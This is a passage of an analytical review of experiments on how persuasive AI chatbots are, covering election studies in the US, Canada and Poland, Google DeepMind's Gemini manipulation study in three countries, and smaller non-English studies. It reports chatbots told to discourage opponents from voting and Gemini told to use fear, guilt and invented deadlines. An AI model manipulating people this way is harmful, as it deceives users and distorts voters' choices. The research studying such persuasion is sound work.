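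In all three countries, the AI was more persuasive with people who initially opposed its candidate than with those who already supported them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the chatbots as better at winning over opponents than at mobilising supporters. The size of this gap is hard to establish. Someone who supports one candidate opposes the other, so comparing the two AIs among Trump supporters, for example, adds together the effects of the AI that backed their candidate and the AI that backed his opponent. To separate these effects, the researchers compared each person's answers before and after the conversation, but such comparisons can mislead near the ends of the scale. Even if the AI has no effect and answers vary only by chance, a supporter who starts at 100 can only stay there or fall, and an opponent who starts at 0 can only stay there or rise.

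The Massachusetts experiment provides a cleaner test, because the researchers randomly assigned strong opponents of the measure either to an AI that argued for it or to the chat about cats. The persuasive AI raised their support by 14.8 points relative to the cat chat, which shows that opponents can change their views substantially, at least on that question.

The AI also changed how people intended to vote. The next table gives the percentage who would choose each candidate, adjusted for their initial choice. The effect is again the difference between the two AIs.

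| Candidate | After the rival's AI | After the candidate's own AI | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 48.5% | 51.6% | 3.1 |
| Trump | 38.8% | 41.0% | 2.2 |
| Carney | 44.9% | 53.4% | 8.4 |
| Poilievre | 26.0% | 35.8% | 9.8 |
| Trzaskowski (first round) | 30.5% | 40.0% | 9.5 |
| Nawrocki (first round) | 13.4% | 19.6% | 6.3 |

(Canadians vote for a local representative, so their question listed the parties with their leaders.)

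After talking to an AI that supported the candidate, 41% of American participants chose Trump and 36% of Canadian participants chose Poilievre, but the AI's effect was more than four times as large for Poilievre. Comparing the two percentages alone would therefore be misleading.

These are stated intentions, because the researchers told participants the truth about the AI before election day to avoid influencing the real vote. Effects of 6 to 10 percentage points across the electorate would be enormous in a close contest. But the studies measured these effects among people who finished a paid conversation, and compared those who heard only one side's chatbot with those who heard only the other's. If both campaigns reached the same voters, much of the effect would probably cancel out.

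### Turnout, persistence and the use of facts

In the United States, each AI encouraged voters who already favoured its candidate to turn out and tried, as instructed, to talk opponents out of voting. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI rated their likelihood of voting 2.1 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump AI, and the corresponding difference for Trump supporters was 2.2 points. Almost all of this difference came from encouraging supporters. Neither AI measurably reduced opponents' willingness to vote.

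In Canada, the AI's effect on turnout intentions among its own candidate's supporters was 0.5 points for Carney and 1.6 for Poilievre, both compatible with zero. In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski AI raised his supporters' likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, while Nawrocki supporters who talked to the pro-Nawrocki AI scored 2.0 points lower than those who talked to the pro-Trzaskowski AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The countries therefore rank differently on turnout than on preference, which is evidence against the idea that some publics are simply more persuadable than others. The evidence is weak because the median likelihood of voting was already 100 before the conversation in nearly every group of supporters, so most participants could not increase much. The American comparison also differed because the rival AI there discouraged voting, whereas in Canada and Poland it only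 had to avoid encouraging it.

The supplement includes evidence on persistence only for the American presidential experiment. The researchers contacted participants again after an average of 41 days, and 84% took part. People who had changed their preference more during the conversation were further from their original answer at the follow-up. From this relationship, the researchers estimate that 34% of the initial change persisted, or 25% if it vanished completely among those who didn't return.

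This method is less reliable than comparing the randomly assigned groups. A participant who changed her first answer for reasons unrelated to the AI, and then kept the new one, would also appear to have been lastingly persuaded. The researchers argue that this probably matters little because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. When they compared the groups directly, they estimated that 26% of the original effect on preference remained at the follow-up, but they could not distinguish this from zero. The remaining effect would be less than one point, which is easy to miss even in a sample of this size. The supplement does not report whether the larger Canadian and Polish effects lasted.

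Unlike the American experiment, the Canadian and Polish ones included versions of the chatbot with one persuasive method removed. One version could not use facts, evidence or reasoned argument. It relied on metaphors instead, comparing Carney to a ship's captain and a skilled gardener. With this version, the effect fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland, again relative to people whose AI argued for the other candidate.

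However, the instructions for this version banned "critical thinking" and counterevidence as well as facts, and one referee called the wording "extremely lobotomizing". The drop therefore shows that some kind of reasoned argument matters, but not how much of the loss is due to the missing facts.

Personalisation seemed to matter much less. In Poland, a chatbot that gave general arguments and ignored the participant's own concerns had an effect of 8.4 points, 1.6 points less than the standard version. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a loss of up to 6 points. Another Polish version, which received no advice on how to persuade, had a similar effect of 8.1 points.

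These results match the British ones on both facts and personalisation. So far, the ranking of methods has held in two more countries, one of them with a different language, as Hackenburg and colleagues expected.

### Why was the American effect so small?

The first version of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* covered only the United States. A referee listed "a U.S.-centric focus" among its limitations, according to the peer review file that *Nature* published with the study. The researchers responded by adding Canada and Poland, which they chose because both were about to hold major elections and members of the team knew the countries well.

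Another referee found the difference between countries in the new results "quite stark" and suspected that the research design was affecting the measurements. The researchers replied that they had compared the standard chatbot in each country, so the versions without facts or personalisation could not be responsible. That is correct, but the standard chatbot had itself changed between the American experiment and the other two.

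| What changed | American presidential race | Canada and Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o, combined with a Perplexity model that could search the web | GPT or DeepSeek at random, plus Llama in Canada |
| Topic | A policy issue or a personal quality | A policy issue only |
| Instruction about opponents' turnout | Discourage them from voting | Avoid encouraging them to vote |
| Candidates | A former president and the sitting vice-president | In each country, one newcomer to electoral politics |
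| Party system | Two main parties | Several parties |
| Participants | Members of two American panels | Canadians and Poles |

The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the smaller American effect: voters already knew a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris; the contest was between two parties; and the instruction to discourage opponents from voting may have made the AI's message less clear. Their data allow at least a rough test of each explanation, and of some other differences in the table.

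The choice of model probably explains little of the difference between countries. In Canada, the effect was 11.0 points with GPT, and the effects with DeepSeek and Llama did not differ significantly from it. In Poland, the effect was 7.6 points with GPT and 11.3 with DeepSeek, a difference that could also be due to chance. With GPT alone, the Canadian effect is still almost four times the American one, and the Polish effect is more than two and a half times as large. Web search could explain the remaining difference only if it had made the American chatbot much less persuasive, which would be surprising given how much facts helped persuasion elsewhere.

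The conversation topic explains a small part of why the effect was smaller in the American experiment. There, conversations about policy had an effect of about 3.8 points, and those about personal qualities about 1.9. All participants in Canada and Poland discussed policy, so 3.8 is the fairer figure for comparison. Using it reduces the gap between the American and Canadian effects from 7.2 points to about 6.2.

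Nai and Vargiu pointed out in their signed referee report that the AI had to praise Trump to Harris supporters while telling them not to vote. The results could be clumsy. In one published example, the AI offers to explain why Trump might suit the participant's concerns "while also exploring why your vote might not significantly impact the outcome". A Harris supporter would almost certainly notice that this supposedly neutral chatbot had an agenda.

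The researchers dropped this instruction in Canada and Poland, and agreed that it may have been counterproductive. But to explain the whole remaining gap with Canada, it would have had to remove about 6.2 of 10 points, more than the 5.9 points lost in Canada when the chatbot was barred from using facts and reasoned argument. It seems unlikely that an awkward aside about turnout reduced persuasion as much as taking away the chatbot's best method, particularly since the instruction applied only to conversations with opponents. The instruction could still account for a point or two, but these experiments can't show whether it did, because the researchers never compared the two sets of instructions in the same country.

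**The number of parties** probably doesn't affect persuasion simply by limiting voters' choice. The main measure in every country was participants' preference between two candidates. Polish participants also answered a question about a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. The effects were larger in the runoff (11.4 percentage points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki) than in the first round (9.5 and 6.3), but they should have been smaller if two-way contests made people harder to persuade. A two-party system might still reduce persuasion by building stronger loyalties over many elections, which a question about a hypothetical runoff can't test.

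Differences between the samples do not obviously explain why Americans were persuaded so much less than Canadians and Poles. Average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 42 in Canada, 54 in the United States and 58 in Poland. Average political interest was 59, 61 and 64, respectively. Americans fall in the middle on both, so neither trait alone can explain the gap between countries. Within the experiments, however, people who trusted AI more tended to be persuaded more.

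Nor did the Americans put less effort into the conversation. Their first messages to the AI averaged 32 words, compared with 24 in Canada and 15 in Poland. (The referees also asked about participants' AI habits, which belong with the evidence on AI experience.)

### What voters already knew

Prior knowledge remains the most promising explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from an experiment in Massachusetts. The researchers ran it in the week before the November 2024 election, when voters were also deciding whether to legalise and regulate certain psychedelics. They divided participants by their initial support for the ballot measure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

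| Initial support | Comparison | Persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | AI arguing for the measure, against the chat about cats | 14.8 |
| 20 to 80 | AI arguing for it, against AI arguing against it | 22.7 |
| Above 80 | AI arguing against the measure, against the chat about cats | 5.6 |

If the two AIs in the middle row were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 11 points, and the average effect of a conversation across all 501 participants was nearly 10 points, compared with about 1.4 in the presidential race. The two averages are not fully comparable, because people with strong views on psychedelics talked only to an AI on the opposite side, which is where the presidential chatbots also did best. This difference matters less because the gap is so large. Even the strong supporters, who moved least, moved much more than the average participant in the presidential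 experiment.

Being American therefore does not make people hard to persuade. It also seems unlikely that the Massachusetts participants were just being agreeable. The conversations changed their views on psychedelics about as much as their views on the measure, changed their views on legalising drugs in general less, and had no detectable effect on their views on cannabis. People who wanted to please the AI would probably have shifted in the same direction on all these questions.

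Few voters would have spent years hearing arguments about psychedelics, whereas almost everyone had heard years of arguments about Trump. In the earlier model of prior knowledge, someone whose knowledge was worth 30 pieces of evidence moved 10 points. For her to move only 3.8 points, which matches the drop from Canada to the American policy conversations, her knowledge would have to be worth about 95 pieces. American voters would therefore need to have known roughly three times as much about their candidates as Canadians did about theirs. That difference is large, but not absurd for an election in which one candidate had already been president and was running for the third time.

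The same explanation fits the results within Canada and Poland less well. Carney and Nawrocki had never held elected office before 2025. Poilievre had led his party since 2022, and Trzaskowski had come close to winning the presidency in 2020. The chatbots had instructions to focus on their own candidate's strengths, so if the explanation were right, those arguing for the newcomers should have had more new information to offer and moved people further.

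The AIs supporting newcomers did not persuade people more than the AIs supporting better-known candidates. In Canada, the pro-Carney AI moved people 4.6 points and the pro-Poilievre AI moved them 5.2, while the two Polish AIs had about the same effect as each other. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for newcomers, and learning about a new candidate also means learning how he compares with the old one. But if familiarity alone could cut an effect by almost two thirds, these results should show some sign of it.

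Firm attitudes could also be the cause. In the American experiment, participants' initial preferences, together with the type of conversation they had, accounted for 94% of the variation in their final preferences. In Canada and Poland the figure was 79% or 80%. Americans mostly kept the view of the two candidates they started with. Their views could have been this firm because they had already heard the arguments, or because of party loyalty.

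In an exploratory analysis, people who were more involved in politics moved less, but this result has the same ambiguity because such people tend to have both more knowledge and stronger loyalties. The Massachusetts ballot measure can't be used to separate the effects of knowledge and loyalty either, because it was unfamiliar and did not ask voters to choose between parties.

A third possible explanation is that many Americans began at exactly 0 or 100 on the scale, so an AI arguing for the candidate they already preferred could not move them any further. Suppose this blocked all movement towards people's preferred candidates in the United States but none in Canada. If AIs arguing for and against those candidates would otherwise have been equally persuasive, the American effect would be half the Canadian one, or about 5 points. The actual effect for policy conversations was 3.8 points. The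 limits of the scale could therefore explain a good part of the gap under these generous assumptions, but probably not all of it, since supporters in Canada were often near the limit too.

### What three countries can show

The direction of the effect is the most secure finding, since AI conversations moved people towards the AI's candidate in three countries with different electoral systems, and in Polish as well as English. The Polish result counts against the idea that AI persuasion is peculiar to English speakers.

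The effect sizes are much harder to interpret. The American effect falls far outside the margin of a quarter proposed earlier, but the design changed along with the country, so the difference is not clear evidence that results fail to carry over. Canada and Poland are a better comparison because their designs were nearly identical, and their effects were almost equal despite the differences in language and in trust in AI. This is encouraging, but the uncertainty of 4 points either way is far too large to show that the effects are the same size.

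Adding more participants in the same three elections would not show why the United States differed from Canada and Poland. With only three countries, any characteristic that separates the United States from both of the others fits the pattern equally well. Trump's fame, the two-party system and the turnout instruction all fit. The length of American campaigns and the amount of political advertising, which the experiments did not measure, might also fit.

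The Massachusetts result supports the conclusion that AI's effect can differ more between contests within one country than between countries, though the evidence does not establish prior knowledge as the cause. A researcher predicting the effect of AI in a new election should probably ask how firmly voters have made up their minds about the choice on the ballot before asking about their nationality.

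Researchers could test this within the United States by randomly assigning voters to discuss either a famous national politician or an obscure local candidate from the same party, using the same model and instructions. A much larger effect for the obscure candidate would point to voters' prior knowledge as the explanation, because party loyalty would apply equally to both. Researchers could also measure the damage done by the turnout instruction by giving it to only half of the chatbots.

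## One test in the United States, Britain and India

The Canadian and Polish election studies added new countries, but both are Western and fairly rich. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a language model made by their employer, Google DeepMind, on 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Indian participants differed from the other two groups on almost every outcome, and the researchers concluded that results from one region may not hold in another. They may be right, but their country comparison mixes people who talked to the AI with people who didn't, so it can't show whether the AI was more or less persuasive in India.

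### Three decisions and a stack of cards

The researchers recruited participants through crowd-working platforms and ran nine studies covering three topics in each country. In the public policy studies, people rated a proposal from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose a complaint (poor sleep, digestion or inflammation) and rated their preference between two invented supplements, one stronger but riskier than the other.

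About a third of participants, the comparison group, then read a set of information cards that all favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of them, the instructions also called for manipulative tactics, such as stirring up fear or guilt or inventing a deadline. For the other half, they prohibited deceiving people or making things up.

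One-sided cards are a demanding comparison because they also persuade people. The Gemini study therefore measures only how much more a conversation persuades people than reading does, as does the British comparison of conversations with persuasive text.

Afterwards everyone gave their rating again, and the researchers recorded four outcomes:

- **Belief reversed.** This applied to people who started on the opposite side from their AI or cards. They had to cross the midpoint of 50.
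- **Belief strengthened.** This applied to people who started on the same side, or at exactly 50. They had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80.
- **Commitment in principle.** People could sign a petition for the side their AI or cards had argued for, or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser.
- **Money committed.** People could give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group or get a trial of the supplement, or stake an extra bonus on their investment plan.

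The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

### The AI against the cards

The table combines the three countries and compares everyone who talked to Gemini with everyone who read the cards. The percentages come from the counts Akbulut and colleagues publish for each group.

| Outcome | Policy: AI / cards | Finance: AI / cards | Health: AI / cards |
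|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 56% / 47% | 45% / 17% | 54% / 58% |
| Belief reversed | 47% / 31% | 64% / 35% | 48% / 46% |
| Commitment in principle | 40% / 34% | 19% / 17% | 21% / 20% |
| Money committed | 15% / 12% | 61% / 52% | 10% / 10% |

Gemini was much more persuasive than the cards about investments, moderately more persuasive about policy and hardly more persuasive about supplements. This is partly because the cards worked better in some subjects than in others. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, strengthened the beliefs of 58% of eligible readers, compared with 17% for the finance cards.

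In the policy conversations, telling Gemini to manipulate people raised the share of its messages containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but it did about equally well on all four outcomes with or without the instruction. The instruction made more difference in health, where Gemini reversed 55% of opposing beliefs with it. Without it, Gemini reversed 41%, fewer than the cards did.

### Indians answered differently

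The researchers compared the countries on each of the four outcomes in each of the three subjects, making 12 comparisons for each pair of countries. India differed significantly from the United States or Britain in 22 of 24 comparisons. Americans and Britons were more alike. The paper's text reports no significant difference between them in nine of 14 comparisons, but only 12 were possible, and the appendix lists seven of those as not significant.

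In policy and health, Indians strengthened their beliefs less often than Americans and Britons did, but committed themselves and their money more often. If Indians were simply easier to persuade, all of these rates should have been higher.

However, these tests combine all three groups within each country, including the people who read the cards, according to the appendix. Of the 10,101 participants in the country comparison, 3,289 never talked to Gemini. The tests therefore establish only that overall outcome levels differed between the countries, not that Gemini's effect did.

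A little algebra shows why such totals don't reveal the AI's effect. In a given country, let $L$ be the percentage of card readers who do something, such as sign a petition, and let $E$ be the number of percentage points that the AI adds. Since two thirds of participants talked to the AI, the percentage for the whole country is

$$L + \tfrac{2}{3}E .$$

Overall signing rates can differ between two countries whether or not the AI's effect does. Suppose, with invented figures, that 34% of all participants sign in one country and 44% in another. In the first country, 30% of card readers and 36% of AI users sign, so the AI adds 6 percentage points. In the second, the rates could be 40% and 46%, in which case the AI also adds 6 points, or 30% and 51%, in which case it adds 21.

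The paper's tables give counts by group and results by country, but neither by group within each country, so readers can't calculate from them whether the AI's advantage over the cards differed between countries.

Akbulut and colleagues made this kind of check for the three subjects. Because Gemini's small advantage in health might have reflected unusually effective cards, they compared the card readers across subjects. The same comparison across countries would have shown how much of the Indian difference existed without any AI.

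### What the totals imply

The published numbers are still enough for a rough test. A p-value from a comparison of two percentages depends on the gap between them and the number of people, so we can estimate the percentages for each country from the p-values, sample sizes and overall totals. The table gives these estimates for policy and health, taking into account the paper's correction for multiple tests. The last column shows the AI's effect relative to the cards for all countries combined.

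| Outcome | India | United States | Britain | AI effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a policy petition | 46% | 34% | 34% | 6.0 |
| Donated to a campaign | 20% | 13% | 9% | 2.6 |
| Asked for health advice | 36% | 16% | 15% | 0.9 |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 23% | 7% | 4% | 0.8 |

The gaps between countries were far larger than the AI's average effect, especially in health. Indians were about three times as likely as Americans, and about six times as likely as Britons, to pay for a supplement trial. Talking to Gemini barely changed how often people paid.

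It is much more plausible that Indian participants were readier to pay for the supplement trial, whether or not they had talked to an AI, than that the AI caused the whole gap. If the AI had caused it all, card readers would have paid at the same rate in every country, their overall rate of 9.7%. By the formula above, the rate among AI users would then be about 30% in India, 6% in the United States and 1% in Britain. Gemini would have made Indians three times as likely to pay and put off nearly all the Britons who would otherwise have paid.

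The petition result is less clear. If card readers signed at the same rate everywhere, Gemini would have added about 19 percentage points in India and almost nothing in the other two countries. That is possible, but an earlier test provides some evidence against it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 British members of Prolific, in which Gemini was told to persuade people and could use manipulative tactics. It beat a set of cards on most measures of belief and behaviour, which included petitions and donations. So Gemini seems to have an advantage over cards in Britain, although the report doesn't give the size of its effect on petitions.

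The AI may not have been equally persuasive in all three countries. If it had added 3 percentage points to the supplement trials in India and nothing elsewhere, the totals would look much the same. But the totals make it unlikely that differences in the AI's effect explain most of the gap in health.

### What else changed with the country

Even separate results for card readers and AI users wouldn't isolate the effect of nationality, because the researchers adapted the studies to each country. On policy, Indian participants discussed replacing farm subsidies with cash, a national minimum wage, or treating gig workers as employees. Americans discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by the police. Britons discussed facial recognition, high-speed rail, or taxes on private schools. India shared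 no policy with either of the other countries. The gap between the effects in the Massachusetts and presidential experiments suggests that changing the topic alone can greatly change the effect.

The Indian funds also had different names and possible returns. The safe fund could gain 12% in a good year or lose 5% in a bad one, while the safe fund in the United States and Britain could gain 8% or lose 2%. The bonus that people could invest was $1 in the United States and £1 in Britain. For India, the bonus is ₹180 (about two dollars) in the main text but ₹60 (less than one dollar) in the instructions to participants. Indians also read in the instructions that they could lose "part or all" of the bonus, while the others read that they could lose half, although the table of payouts shows a loss of half for everyone. Any of these differences could change how many people chose to invest.

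Health is the best subject for comparing countries because the supplements and cards were the same in all three, so the topic can't explain the gaps between countries. The gaps could still be due to money, since giving up a fifth of a bonus may be a bigger sacrifice in one country than in another. They could also reflect how people usually get medical advice, since a free consultation with a health adviser may be more attractive where seeing a doctor is expensive or slow.

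Recruitment probably differed too. The paper thanks one person for helping to collect the American and British data, and 15 people for the Indian data, which suggests a separate operation in India. If the Indian team recruited people differently, or had more contact with them, the Indian participants may have been more eager to cooperate.

The researchers don't state which language people used with Gemini. They print the Indian policies, petitions and instructions in English, so the conversations may well have been in English. If so, the Indian participants came from the minority of Indians who read and write English comfortably, and the study doesn't measure how persuasive Gemini would be in Hindi or Tamil.

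### How answering habits could produce the same pattern

The combination of weaker belief changes and more commitments is easier to explain if both measures partly reflect how people answer questions, rather than persuasion alone. Two answering habits that need not have anything to do with AI would be enough to produce it.

Some people avoid the ends of a scale. Suppose two people lean towards a policy and become equally convinced of it, with their true support rising from 60 to 85. The first reports those numbers. The second dislikes extreme answers and reports numbers half as far from the middle, so her answers go from 55 to 67.5. She would have had to reach 77.5 to count as having strengthened her belief, so the study counts only the first person as having done so.

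The same habit wouldn't affect reversals. If both people had instead moved from 40 to 60, the cautious one would report 45 and then 55. Both would still cross the midpoint and count as reversals. A population that avoids extreme answers should therefore show fewer strengthened beliefs but about as many reversed ones.

The Indian results fit this prediction fairly well. On strengthened beliefs, India differed from both other countries in every subject, with p-values below 0.001. On reversed beliefs, two of the six comparisons with India were not significant, and the other four had p-values between 0.005 and 0.03. P-values are only a rough guide to the size of the gaps, but the groups were similar enough in size for the contrast to be informative.

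The contrast may also arise because people in different countries started with different ratings. Someone who begins at 90 needs to move only 5 points to count as having strengthened her belief, while someone who begins at 60 needs to move 20. If more Indians began near the middle, fewer would pass the test even if everyone moved equally far. The paper's tables don't give starting ratings by country, so we can't distinguish this explanation from a habit of avoiding extreme answers.

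The other habit is agreeing to requests, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Each participant received two requests after the task, both from the people paying them. If participants in one country are more inclined to say yes, from politeness or because they think it is expected, they will sign more petitions and accept more consultations whatever they have just read. People can also take some of these actions without being persuaded. Someone who rejected everything Gemini said about sleeping tablets could still want to talk to a health adviser, and would count as a success.

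Comparing AI users with card readers in the same country removes much of this problem, because a habit of agreeing raises the rates in both groups. The comparison works less well for strengthened beliefs. If people avoid the ends of the scale, fewer in either group reach the threshold, and the gap between the groups can shrink. The AI would then appear less persuasive in that country even if it had changed people's minds just as much. The average change in ratings would be a better measure than the share of people who pass a threshold, though avoiding the ends of the scale would shrink that too. Reversed beliefs may be the fairest of the four outcomes for comparing countries, and India stood out least on that outcome.

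### What a proper comparison could find

There is good reason to think that a chatbot's effects can vary with the user. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports experiments in several countries in which researchers made a chatbot more humanlike. People everywhere saw it as more human, but their trust and engagement changed only in certain groups of users. The effect of the design therefore differed between groups, which is the kind of evidence the Gemini study would need for its claim about regions.

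Akbulut and colleagues must have the data to calculate the AI's effect in each country, and they say they aim to release it. Google DeepMind has released the study's materials, according to its announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), so other researchers could repeat the experiment in more countries.

But even the full data would leave a lot of uncertainty. Only about 340 Indians would have read the policy cards, and about 680 would have discussed policy with Gemini. For petitions, the difference between the AI's effect in India and its effect in the other two countries combined would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, while the AI's average effect on signing was only 6 points. The study would probably miss a difference even if Gemini were twice as persuasive in India as in the West.

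## Experiments in other countries and languages

The Indian participants in the Gemini study probably chatted in English, so the Polish election experiment is still the strongest evidence that an AI can persuade people in another language. Smaller experiments extend the evidence to Hebrew, Japanese and Spanish. None had a no-persuasion control group in the same language, so their results cannot be compared with the 9.4-point effect in Britain, but they offer some clues about why language might matter and how to find out.

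### Hebrew, Japanese and Spanish

For *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), Havin and Kleinman recruited 200 people in Israel through public online groups rather than a survey panel. They were still volunteers, and their average age was 29. Each answered five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to raise child allowances or tax fatty food. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. Two groups discussed the questions on the messaging app Telegram, either with a bot based on GPT-4 or with another person. The other two read short paragraphs by GPT-4 or by a person. Everyone knew whether they were dealing with AI or a person, and the study was in Hebrew.

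When participants answered the questions again, those who had talked to the bot changed 19.2% of their answers, and those who had talked to a person changed 23.6%. Those who had read paragraphs changed 18.4% if an AI wrote them and 21.2% if a human did. Havin and Kleinman count all four results as significant persuasion because the confidence intervals exclude zero. But a share of changed answers can't be negative, so an interval above zero shows only that some answers changed. Without a group that answered twice with no conversation or reading in between, we can't tell how much of the 19.2% the bot caused.

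The researchers gave the bot random opinions, which provides better evidence. If people had changed their answers only by chance, they would have done so equally often whether or not the bot disagreed with them. They changed more often after disagreement, especially in conversation. The same data could give a proper estimate of the persuasion effect by comparing people whose bot favoured "yes" with people whose bot favoured "no".

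The bot did about as well as the human partners, which is also what Hölbling and colleagues found on average in mostly American studies. But the margin of error on the comparison between the bot and the human partners is at least 7 percentage points either way. The human partners were also ordinary participants whose only task was to discuss all five topics, while the bot was instructed to be assertive and use examples. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 argues as well in Hebrew as a Hebrew speaker who is trying to persuade.

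*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested AI persuasion on 480 members of CrowdWorks, a Japanese site for paid online tasks. GPT-4.1 urged each of them to eat more regularly or more healthily. A quarter of the participants talked only to GPT-4.1. For the rest, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener. In one group, Yuu had a friendly chat with the participant first and then accepted the advice halfway through. In another, Yuu accepted the advice without the chat, and in the last, Yuu chatted but stayed sceptical.

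Attitudes improved by 0.63 steps more on a five-step scale when the friendly Yuu accepted the advice than when the friendly Yuu stayed sceptical. That is about 16 points on a 0 to 100 scale, which is a lot for a change in a bystander's behaviour. More than half of this difference came from the sceptical Yuu, who reduced the attitude change by 0.36 steps compared with the persuader alone. The friendly, persuaded Yuu increased it by only about 0.27 steps, which was not statistically significant.

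These comparisons between groups are sound, but the total change within each group does not measure persuasion. Before the conversation, the researchers asked how often people usually ate three meals a day, and afterwards they asked how often people would like to. Someone who skips breakfast and wishes she didn't would have shown an improvement without talking to anybody. Participants had also practised judging whether an AI listener had accepted persuasion, which must have made the study's purpose fairly obvious. The experiment took place in only one country, so it can't show whether Yuu's influence was due to Japanese conformity.

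In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 400 native English speakers and 320 native Spanish speakers through Prolific. The Spanish speakers lived in the United States. Participants read an advertisement for the World Wildlife Fund in their native language, then split £1.50 between themselves and the charity. People had written some of the advertisements, Llama 3.1 had written others, and some were written jointly. In both languages, average donations were about the same whoever wrote the text.

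That could mean that AI and human writers are equally persuasive, or that none of the advertisements had much effect. The second seems more likely, because in one group of English speakers who read only the WWF's mission statement, 16% gave nothing, compared with 31% of those who read English advertisements by unaided human writers. No comparable group was tested in Spanish, so the experiment can't show whether the Spanish advertisements raised donations at all.

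| Experiment | Country and language | Participants | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Poland, Polish | 2,118 panel members | AI arguing for the other candidate | 9.9 points |
| Havin and Kleinman | Israel, Hebrew | 200 from public online groups | Human partner | 19.2% of answers changed with AI, 23.6% with a person |
| Sasaki and Inaba | Japan, Japanese | 480 from CrowdWorks | Persuading AI without a second AI | About 0.27 steps more with a friendly, persuaded second AI (not significant) |
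| Biswas and colleagues | United States, Spanish | 320 from Prolific | Advertisements by people | No difference in average donations |

There is even less evidence in Chinese and German. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a spoken chatbot in a virtual-reality headset argued against the views of 24 people, 17 in Mandarin and seven in English. These groups are far too small to compare. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a German chatbot that helps people decide how to vote. Users reported their political attitudes before and after using it, but the chatbot was designed to inform them, so any change would not measure how well an AI can argue for one side.

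None of these studies measured persuasion in Dutch, Korean, Arabic, Portuguese, Hindi or an African language, and only the Japanese study is about health. Such experiments may exist, particularly on vaccination and other public health campaigns, where chatbots are an obvious tool. Among the studies compared here, the evidence that AI can persuade people in languages other than English comes mainly from one Polish experiment.

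### Weaker arguments or warier listeners

If an AI were less persuasive in Hebrew than in English, the reason could again be either the model's weaker Hebrew or its listeners' wariness of AI.

Models can perform worse in some languages. Biswas and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 in English and Spanish before running their experiment. It paraphrased equally well in both, but in English it followed instructions much better and did better on a test based on persuasive dialogue from video games. They used a small version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the gap can be narrower in stronger models. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English and 84% in Spanish on a general knowledge test they cite, while a small model from the previous Llama generation could correctly define only 42 of 100 Spanish words.

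Spanish is among the languages with the most training text, so gaps are probably wider in most others. Newer models may have closed much of the gap in widely used languages since these tests.

However, worse performance on tests does not necessarily make a model less persuasive. In Britain, the conversations that researchers expected to be most persuasive contained nearly twice the usual share of inaccurate claims. A model that makes more factual errors in a language could therefore be just as convincing in it, as long as its sentences still sound fluent and specific.

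Comparing AI with human writers can help isolate the quality of the model. If Llama wrote badly in Spanish, its Spanish advertisements should have done worse against human ones than its English advertisements did. Any difference in generosity between Spanish and English speakers would cancel out, because each comparison stays within one language. Biswas and colleagues found no sign of a Spanish disadvantage, but donations responded so little to the advertisements that even a large difference in quality might not have shown up.

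Their results also offer weak evidence that Spanish and English speakers react differently to AI. Among Spanish-speaking women, those who thought an AI had written the advertisement gave £0.73 on average, compared with £0.94 for those who thought a person had. The share who gave nothing was 23% in the first group and 6% in the second. English speakers didn't show this pattern. But people stated this belief after deciding how much to give, and their guesses were unrelated to who had actually written the text. Some may have given little for other reasons and then judged the advertisement more harshly. The pattern also appeared clearly in only one of four groups, so it needs replication.

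In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, a larger study of how people react to chatbots, 3,500 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in languages including Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese. The researchers had planned to include China, but GPT-4o was blocked there. In the main experiment, 2,400 people in six countries talked with the chatbot about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had a human name, an informal style and humanlike pauses, and whether it was warm and asked personal follow-up questions.

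Across the six countries, people sent more messages to the most humanlike version of the chatbot than to the least humanlike one, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. But they didn't entrust more points to it in a game that measured trust. The results differed by country. Humanlike design made Brazilians more engaged and more likely to say they trusted the AI. In Japan, the version with a human name and informal style but without the extra warmth reduced people's stated trust and their desire to use the chatbot again.

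These differences are plausible, but the study was too small to establish them. Only about 100 people in each country talked to each version. The margin of error for the difference between two versions is therefore about 0.28 standard deviations within one country, and about 0.39 when comparing that difference between two countries. Even the effect on engagement in the pooled sample was smaller than that. The researchers call the country results exploratory.

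The study also didn't measure persuasion, because the chatbot wasn't arguing for anything. Its results would matter for persuasion if a style that lowers trust also makes arguments less effective. The evidence for that from the election experiments is only correlational.

### American and Chinese labels

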